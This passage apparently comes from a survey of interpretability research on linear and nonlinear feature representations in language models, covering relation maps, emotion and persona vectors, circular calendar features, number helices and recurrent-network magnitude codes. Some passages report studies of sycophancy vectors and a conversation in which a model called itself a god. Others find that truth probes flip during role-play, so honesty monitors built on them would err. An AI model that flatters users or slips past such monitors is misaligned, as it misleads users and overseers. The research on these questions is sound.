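Hernandez and colleagues suggested that some relations, such as a company's chief executive, have no good map because they have too many possible answers. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found a strong connection between whether a relation has a good map and how often its subjects and objects appear together in the training text.

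They studied GPT-J and two open OLMo models, whose developers published the training data in order. They used this order to count how often pairs such as France and Paris had occurred together by each of eight points in training, and they fit the affine maps at the same points. In the OLMo models, the average count of these pairs for a relation correlated at 0.82 with how well edits based on its map worked. The correlation was 0.66 for counts of subjects alone and 0.59 for counts of objects alone.

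A relation consistently had a nearly perfect map, with an editing score above 0.9, once its pairs had occurred together often enough on average:

| Model | Average co-occurrences |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

In the OLMo models, it didn't matter whether a relation passed the threshold early or late in training. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to tell. The thresholds are not strict, since some rarer relations also had good maps.

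Frequent facts are also easier to learn, so the maps might simply reflect what the model has learned. Merullo and colleagues found that learning facts and having a map for them mostly coincide, with some exceptions. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but its editing score was only 44%. These stars and constellations had occurred together only about 21 times on average. So a model can learn rare facts without a single affine map for them, which is evidence against the strong claim that all features are linear. Conversely, an early version of a model scored 65% on edits for the countries that foods come from, but answered only 42% of the questions correctly.

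The study doesn't show that frequency causes linearity, because relations differ in other ways, including the number of possible answers. Training models on text with altered frequencies would be a better test. The connection is still strong enough to be useful. Merullo and colleagues used the quality of the maps to predict how often objects occurred in the training data. For relations left out of the fitting, about 70% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the actual count. Some were far off, including one for the constellation Boötes that was 346 times too high.

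### Character traits and emotions

More recent work from AI companies looks for directions that affect how a chatbot behaves. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, studied traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They instructed small open models to show or avoid a trait, then subtracted the average activations for replies that avoided it from the average for replies that showed it. They could use the resulting vector to detect the trait, or add it to a model's activations to strengthen the trait.

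In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. To get the vector for an emotion, the researchers averaged the activations over its stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the main directions of variation in neutral text.

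The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. If a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol, raising the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams increases the projection onto "terrified", but only in the later layers. The vectors vary most along directions that roughly match two dimensions psychologists use to describe human emotions, how pleasant an emotion is and how intense. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since even simple word vectors might show the same structure.

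For the intervention, the researchers had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector at the words describing an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a vector correlated at 0.85 with how well its projection had predicted the original ratings. Because the researchers added the vectors at the activity's description, they may have changed how the model interpreted the activity rather than anything like its mood. The paper stresses that the results don't imply that the model feels emotions.

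One of their negative results is a warning against relying on a probe's accuracy alone. They trained a classifier to identify a speaker's lasting emotional state, even when the speaker hides it or talks about something else. Its accuracy ranged from 39% to 83% across settings, compared with 7% for guessing among the 15 emotions. But the passages it scored highest in ordinary documents had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

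### Concepts that a model could put into words

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and others at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which extends the Jacobian method from single relations to everything the model might say. For each layer $\ell$, they averaged the effect of an activation on the final layer over a thousand prompts and over the current and all later positions:

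$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, is the direction for one token in the vocabulary. Adding a token's direction to an activation makes the model more likely, on average, to output that token now or later.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". In the middle layers, the activations project strongly onto "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this, the researchers exchanged "spider" for "ant". If $c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2$ is the part of the activation $h$ in the plane of the two directions $v_1$ and $v_2$, the exchange is

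$$h' = h + (c_1 - c_2)(v_2 - v_1).$$

With $c_1 = 3$ for "spider" and $c_2 = 0.5$ for "ant", this swaps the two values and leaves everything perpendicular to the plane unchanged. The model then answered "6". Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that fits the swapped-in concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The swap might have changed the answer directly, if the "spider" direction already contained some of "8". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network, so the model seems to use the concept before it has computed the answer. The same direction also works for different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" could change the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to match, although swaps of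 this kind succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials at normal strength.

In the most informative experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations at the tokens of the question that followed. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" could be decoded from the activations in both tasks, but changing it affected only the first. An intervention that has no effect on one task therefore doesn't show that the model never uses a direction.

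These directions account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. The researchers split ordinary probes for the intermediate concepts into a part built from a few of these directions and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, although the remainder was much larger. They conclude that these directions have a special role in reasoning, similar to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available throughout the brain. But some of the difference comes from the method, which selects directions by their effect on the output. The method also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the model.

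### Images and AlphaZero

Linear probes were first used on image classifiers, and later work found that linear maps can also connect image models to language models. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022), Jack Merullo and colleagues trained a single linear map from the activations of an image model to the input of a language model, without changing either model. The language model could then describe images, which is evidence that it used the information in those activations, as well as evidence that the information could be decoded. Gurnee and Tegmark compare their space neurons to "region" neurons that Gabriel Goh and colleagues had found in a model of images and text. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues applied linear probes to AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. They could decode many human chess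 concepts from its activations, but this doesn't show that AlphaZero uses those concepts to choose its moves.

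## Features that are not single directions

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes read years along a straight line, which suits years because they never repeat. Days of the week form a cycle, so a line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends although they are neighbours. A circle keeps all neighbours together but needs two dimensions. Features like this count against the strongest version of the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature is a single direction.

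In an appendix to "Toy Models of Superposition", Elhage and colleagues considered a different exception, a scheme for storing two numbers in one dimension. They also referred readers to an appendix on features with several dimensions. Chris Olah, one of the paper's main contributors, later admitted in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that they had never published that appendix.

### Two numbers in one dimension

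Let $x$ and $y$ be numbers between 0 and 1, and let $Z$ be a whole number. The scheme stores both as

$$t = \frac{\lfloor Zx \rfloor + y}{Z},$$

where $\lfloor\ \rfloor$ means rounding down. With $Z = 10$, $x = 0.37$ and $y = 0.52$, the rounded part is 3 and $t = 0.352$. The first digit shows that $x$ is between 0.3 and 0.4, and the remaining digits give $y$ exactly. If $x$ and $y$ are independent and evenly spread, a linear probe on $t$ can explain 98% of the variance of $x$ but only 1% of the variance of $y$.

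Even with $Z = 3$, the scheme can estimate $x$ as the middle of the third that contains it, with an average squared error of 1/108, compared with 1/12 for the best linear scheme. A network can't round exactly, because rounding has jumps and networks compute continuous functions. But it can replace each jump with a steep slope, and Elhage and colleagues found that this approximation still beat linear compression when $Z$ was 3 and the slopes were 0.1 wide.

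Elhage and colleagues nevertheless expect such codes to be rare in trained networks. The network would have to unpack the numbers before computing with them, so packing would be worthwhile only if the numbers had to stay in the residual stream for many layers. Gradient descent may also have trouble learning steep slopes that match at both ends. And each of the $Z$ segments takes about 12 neurons, so the scheme needs 36 neurons before it beats linear compression. They suspect that superposition compresses better in large models, though they call this just intuition. If a network did use such a code, they expect that researchers could reverse-engineer the packing and unpacking like any other computation. The code would be a serious obstacle only if the network did complicated work on the packed numbers without unpacking them.

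### When a feature really has two dimensions

Two ordinary features side by side also take up two dimensions, so a definition has to exclude that case. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature $f$ reducible if some rotation $R$ and shift $c$ split it into two parts,

$$Rf + c = \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix},$$

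that are either statistically independent or never active together. Their example of independent parts is the latitude and longitude of a place, and their example of parts that never occur together is a separate direction for each breed of dog. A feature is irreducible, and so truly multidimensional, if no rotation and shift splits it in either way.

By this definition, the earlier example of a model that stores a count of people at the corners of a square is reducible if all four counts are equally common, because the two coordinates are then independent. The plane of two truth directions that Bürger and colleagues found is also reducible if half of the true statements and half of the false ones are negated. But the coordinates of points on a circle depend on each other. If a day's first coordinate is 1, its second must be 0, and if the first is near 0, the second must be near 1 or −1. Rotating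 the circle doesn't remove this dependence.

Real activations never fit the definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how reducible a feature is in two ways. The first is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations, which is zero if the parts are independent. The second is the largest share of inputs that any single projection of the feature maps close to zero. If the days are equally common and form an exact heptagon, this share is 2/7, because no straight line passes through more than two corners. For the breeds of dog it would be close to 1, since any one breed is usually absent.

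### Finding the circles

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for such features. If an autoencoder had only two latents for a circle, both would have to be active for almost every day of the week, which the sparsity penalty discourages. It is more likely to learn many latents with similar directions, each covering a short stretch of the circle. The researchers therefore grouped latents by cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes.

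In GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. Among 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a combined score for irreducibility. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a larger open model. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first reflected how strongly the feature was active. The full shape is therefore closer to a cone that widens as the activation gets stronger.

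The researchers found few other shapes they could interpret. They don't know whether such features are rare, have more than two dimensions, or were missed by their search.

### Two days after Friday

A circle makes calendar arithmetic simple. Put Monday at 0 degrees and give each day $360/7 \approx 51.4$ degrees. Friday is four steps from Monday, at 205.7 degrees. Adding two days turns it by another 102.9 degrees to 308.6, which is Sunday. In coordinates, Friday is at $(-0.90, -0.43)$ and the rotation is

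$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.22 & -0.97 \\ 0.97 & -0.22 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} -0.90 \\ -0.43 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.62 \\ -0.78 \end{pmatrix},$$

the position of Sunday. Four days after Friday is at 411.4 degrees, the same point as 51.4, so the answer is Tuesday. If a model stored the days as the numbers 0 to 6 along one direction, it would need an extra rule to subtract 7 whenever the sum passed 6.

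The circle of days also has no single "next day" vector of the kind that "king − man + woman" relies on. The seven steps from each day to the next lead back to the start, so they add up to zero. If they were all the same vector, that vector would have to be zero.

Engels and colleagues tested three models on all 49 prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is", with offsets of one to seven days, and on all 144 similar prompts about months. The table shows the number of correct answers.

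| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the arithmetic. The two larger models did no better than chance on the same problems written as plain modular addition, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

### Changing the day

To test whether the larger models use the circle, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear probe from the top five principal components at the day's token to the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ for that day. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything else in the activation with its average over all the prompts, so that only the circle carried information about the day at that token.

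In the early layers, this edit changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than copying all five principal components. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the score of the answer for the new day averaged 2.58 higher than the original answer's, which corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1. The edits stopped working around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token.

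The probe was trained on these same prompts, so the plane it found might matter only for them. To check this, the researchers used the plane that the autoencoder had found in ordinary text. At layer 8, it did nearly as well as the probe's plane, with an average difference of 2.01. It did better when they moved it to layer 6 without refitting, with an average difference of 2.32, while the probe from layer 8 had no effect there.

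Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, at 100 angles and many distances from the centre. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. They take this as evidence that the model treats the circle as a single two-dimensional feature. But a model with seven separate "day" directions arranged in the same plane might behave the same way, since the direction with the largest dot product is always the one nearest in angle. The edits also don't show that the model computes the answer by rotating the circle.

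Their test of continuity separates the two accounts better. In Mistral, "very early on Tuesday" lies closer to Monday than "Tuesday" does, and "very late on Tuesday" lies closer to Wednesday. There would be no reason to expect this if the model represented the days as seven unrelated directions. However, the test measured only where the activations lie, not whether the model uses the positions in between.

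### A circle from word counts

The order of the months may come from simple text statistics rather than calculation. The autoencoder that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia only records which words occur in a passage and does no calendar arithmetic, yet its twelve directions for the months form a circle. Principal component analysis of the raw word counts also places the months in a circle, because neighbouring months tend to occur together. When the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the main directions of variation include a sine wave and a cosine wave over the months, and plotting one against the other gives a circle.

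This would explain why GPT-2 has circles that it can't use for arithmetic. It also makes a circle weaker evidence for a two-dimensional feature. In the Wikipedia model, each month is a separate feature with its own direction, and the twelve directions are arranged in a circle.

The arrangement also depends on how many dimensions the model has. Prieto and colleagues trained small autoencoders on 12 artificial features with the same circular pattern of correlations. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it stored them as antipodal pairs. With twelve, each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to the others.

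### Numbers on a helix and characters on a curve

Ordinary numbers both increase and repeat, since their last digits run from 0 to 9 over and over. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark fitted the activations of three mid-sized models for the numbers 0 to 99 with the formula

$$h(a) \approx C\left(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_2},\ \dots\right)^\top,$$

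where $C$ is a fitted matrix and the periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. A circle combined with steady movement along a line is a helix, and this is a helix with four circles at once. Their interventions indicate that the models use it for addition and subtraction.

The circle with period 10 represents a number's last digit as an angle, with 36 degrees per digit. To add 27 and 35, the angles 7 × 36 = 252 degrees and 5 × 36 = 180 degrees are summed to give 432 degrees. This is equivalent to 72 degrees, the angle for a last digit of 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers by combining angles this way, as small networks trained on modular addition do. The formula for the helix is linear in nine quantities, the number itself and eight sines and cosines, so whether the helix counts as a nonlinear representation again depends on the choice of features.

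*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Wes Gurnee, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) found curved representations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. To predict line breaks in fixed-width text, the model must track how many characters the current line already contains, even though it receives tokens rather than characters. The study found that the model represents this count along a curve in a low-dimensional space, with several autoencoder latents each covering a range of counts.

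Attention heads rotate the curve for the current character count relative to a similar curve for the line width, which gives an estimate of how many characters are left in the line. The model represents this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a straight boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. Interventions supported this account.

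If a model represents counts along a straight line, a neuron that applies a threshold to a weighted sum can respond to all counts above 40 or all counts below it, but not only to counts near 40. On a circular arc, each count lies farther out than the others in some direction, so a single neuron can detect it.

### Storing a sequence by size

All these curves lie in a small subspace that a linear probe can find. Csordás, Potts and colleagues describe a stranger code, and theirs is the case of recurrent networks mentioned earlier. In Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, the networks read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them. Everything the network remembers at the end of the input is in one vector $h$, which it updates at each token by

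$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is the proposed new content, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and the gate $z_t$, with entries between 0 and 1, sets how much of the new content to let in.

In a large network, the gates for different entries closed sharply at different times, so each position in the sequence kept its own part of the vector. In a network with 64 entries, all the gates closed gradually together, so each new token entered at a smaller scale than the one before.

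Suppose that token A has the vector $(1, 0)$ and B has $(0, 1)$, and that the scales for three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, B is then

$$(1, 0) + 0.1\,(0, 1) + 0.01\,(0, 1) = (1,\ 0.11).$$

The network can read the largest token, subtract it, and continue with the next. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion. The encoding resembles the packing scheme of Elhage and colleagues, which stored one number in the first digit and another in the later digits. The second and third positions both use the second coordinate, so neither has a direction of its own.

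Adding $0.1\,(A - B) = (0.1, -0.1)$ changes the second token from B to A and gives $(1.1, 0.01)$, the code for A, A, B. The researchers' intervention likewise adds the difference between two learned token vectors, multiplied by a scale that a short formula computes from the position. They compared it with linear interventions, which look for a separate subspace for each position, or for each pair of neighbouring tokens, and copy its contents from another sequence. The table gives the percentage of edits that produced the intended output.

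| Intervention | 48 entries | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each token | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Subspace for each pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Scaled difference | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The two smallest networks repeated whole sequences correctly 95% and 97% of the time, so forgetting the tokens doesn't explain why the linear edits failed. The search method can also work on networks this small, since it succeeded on a control network of the same size that did not receive its own outputs as input. The smallest networks are therefore a convincing counterexample to the claim that networks learn only linear representations. The evidence from the larger networks is less clear, because both kinds of edit work on them.

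Transformers have less reason to use magnitude codes. They keep a separate activation vector for every token, and attention can read any earlier one, so they don't need to fit a whole sequence into one vector. They also lack a gate that repeatedly shrinks the contents of a position, and they have far more dimensions than the recurrent networks that used magnitude codes. Csordás and colleagues chose recurrent networks partly because of structured state-space models, a newer alternative to transformers that also compresses the past into a running state. If magnitude codes appear in large language models, they seem more likely to appear in state-space models than in transformers.

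### Directions that shift during a conversation

Even when a feature is a single direction, the direction's meaning can change with context. Researchers usually fit a probe on short, isolated texts and assume that its direction means the same thing everywhere. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*.

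They asked yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and recorded the activation at the answer, once for "Yes" and once for "No". A logistic regression learned to separate correct from incorrect answers. With $\phi$ for its score before the sigmoid, they summarised how well it did on a set of questions by the margin

$$\sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right],$$

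where $a_i^+$ is the correct answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ the incorrect one. A negative margin means that the direction tends to score the wrong answers higher.

In a first test, the user opened the conversation by declaring an "opposite day" and asking for reversed answers. After three exchanges, the margin was negative. A direction for ethical judgements also reversed. The probes may have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so for the main experiments the researchers added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data. The resulting direction separated correct from incorrect answers with or without the opposite-day instruction.

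In two longer conversations, even this direction reversed on questions about the subject of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" The margin became negative on those questions but stayed roughly the same on general science questions. One conversation was a published exchange about whether a model is conscious, and in the other the model praised the power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the layers, where the direction first became reliable, and continued through the later ones.

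The researchers replayed both conversations as if Gemma had written them, though it had not. A conversation that Gemma did take part in gave similar results. When the script was an argument between two models about their own consciousness, the representation shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. A science fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's representations change with the role it is playing.

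The model's assessment of the facts may not have changed. Training on opposite-day questions rules out that the direction tracks whether to reverse an answer on request. But the direction could still track what the current speaker believes, since on science questions this matches the truth with or without the instruction to reverse the answers. The questions about consciousness also have no agreed answers, although the chakra conversation gave similar results with questions whose answers are less ambiguous.

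This is not necessarily evidence against linear representation. A "mine" direction in Othello-GPT stands for black on one move and white on the next because the stable feature is relative to the player. "True according to the current speaker" could also be a stable feature with a fixed direction. But a monitor that checked whether an answer falls on the "factual" side would make errors whether or not such a feature exists. Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering along a direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation, so testing a steering vector only on short prompts may not show how it behaves later on.

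### Olah's reply

Olah thinks that the definition in "Toy Models" ran together two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. In his post for Anthropic, he keeps only the second, which requires that features add and that scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense, and their own version of the superposition hypothesis keeps the sum,

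$$h = \sum_i V_i\, f_i,$$

but lets each $f_i$ be a short list of numbers and $V_i$ a matrix with one column for each of them.

Olah prefers this definition for a practical reason. If some features have several dimensions, most interpretability methods need little change, but if features don't add, researchers would have to rethink even how to interpret a network's weights. Existing evidence from probes and steering also remains valid if features have several dimensions. "Tuesday" still has a direction on the circle, so a probe can find it and adding a vector can strengthen it. A circle is then something like an infinite collection of one-dimensional features, none more basic than the others. He suggests continuity as a reason to call it one feature, for example if midnight on Tuesday lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found something close to this in Mistral.

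The scaling condition requires each point on a curve to keep its meaning as its vector grows or shrinks, so only a change of angle can change the meaning. The cones in GPT-2 meet this condition, since distance from the centre represents intensity and the angle represents the day. The recurrent networks violate it because a vector's length encodes position rather than intensity. In the example above, shrinking the vector for "A in first place" to a tenth of its length turns it into "A in second place". The contributions still add, which is why the scaled edits work.

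### What the broader claim excludes

Critics reply that the broader claim excludes little. If a feature may have any number of dimensions, the entire activation vector could count as one feature, and the sum would have a single term. A commenter on Lewis Smith's *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* assumes that everything is nonlinear until someone proves otherwise. The commenter thinks it wishful to hope that the nonlinear parts will turn out to be unimportant, since people use neural networks to learn functions they couldn't have thought of. Smith separates the hypothesis from another that often accompanies it, that the linear features will make sense to people, and either could be true without the other.

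Victor Veitch co-wrote the paper on three senses of "linear". In his talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, he recalls that he soon stopped trying to decide whether the linear representation hypothesis was true and instead tried to work out what it meant.

The objection applies much less to claims about specific features than to the general claim. A researcher who says that days of the week lie in a particular plane, and that their contribution adds to those of other features, can be wrong about the plane, the addition or the scaling. Olah considered also requiring that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity with little noise, but wasn't confident that this belonged in the definition. Without this condition, a model could represent features by adding them together in a way that a linear probe couldn't read. Engels and colleagues also require features to have few dimensions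 and be irreducible. But these requirements are purely statistical, so a shape can meet them even if the model never uses it.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Denis Sutter and colleagues, shows that dropping linearity altogether creates a worse problem. It examines a common test of whether a network carries out some algorithm. The researcher chooses a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, swaps the part of the activation that corresponds to one variable between two inputs, and checks that the output changes as it would under the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues prove, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that if the map can be any function, any network can be matched to any algorithm. In their experiments on identifying which of two people a sentence refers to, learned nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy even for language models with random weights,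 which can't do the task.

The reason resembles the problem with nonlinear probes. If the activations preserve the input, a sufficiently powerful map can compute the algorithm's variables from them and translate any change back into activations. An unrestricted map will therefore find whatever algorithm the researcher is looking for, but a linear map may miss a code like that of the recurrent networks.

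Csordás and colleagues left their edit little room to solve the task itself, because it can only add a difference between two token vectors, at a scale that depends on the position. More flexible maps need the same control as the Othello probes, a comparison with an untrained network.
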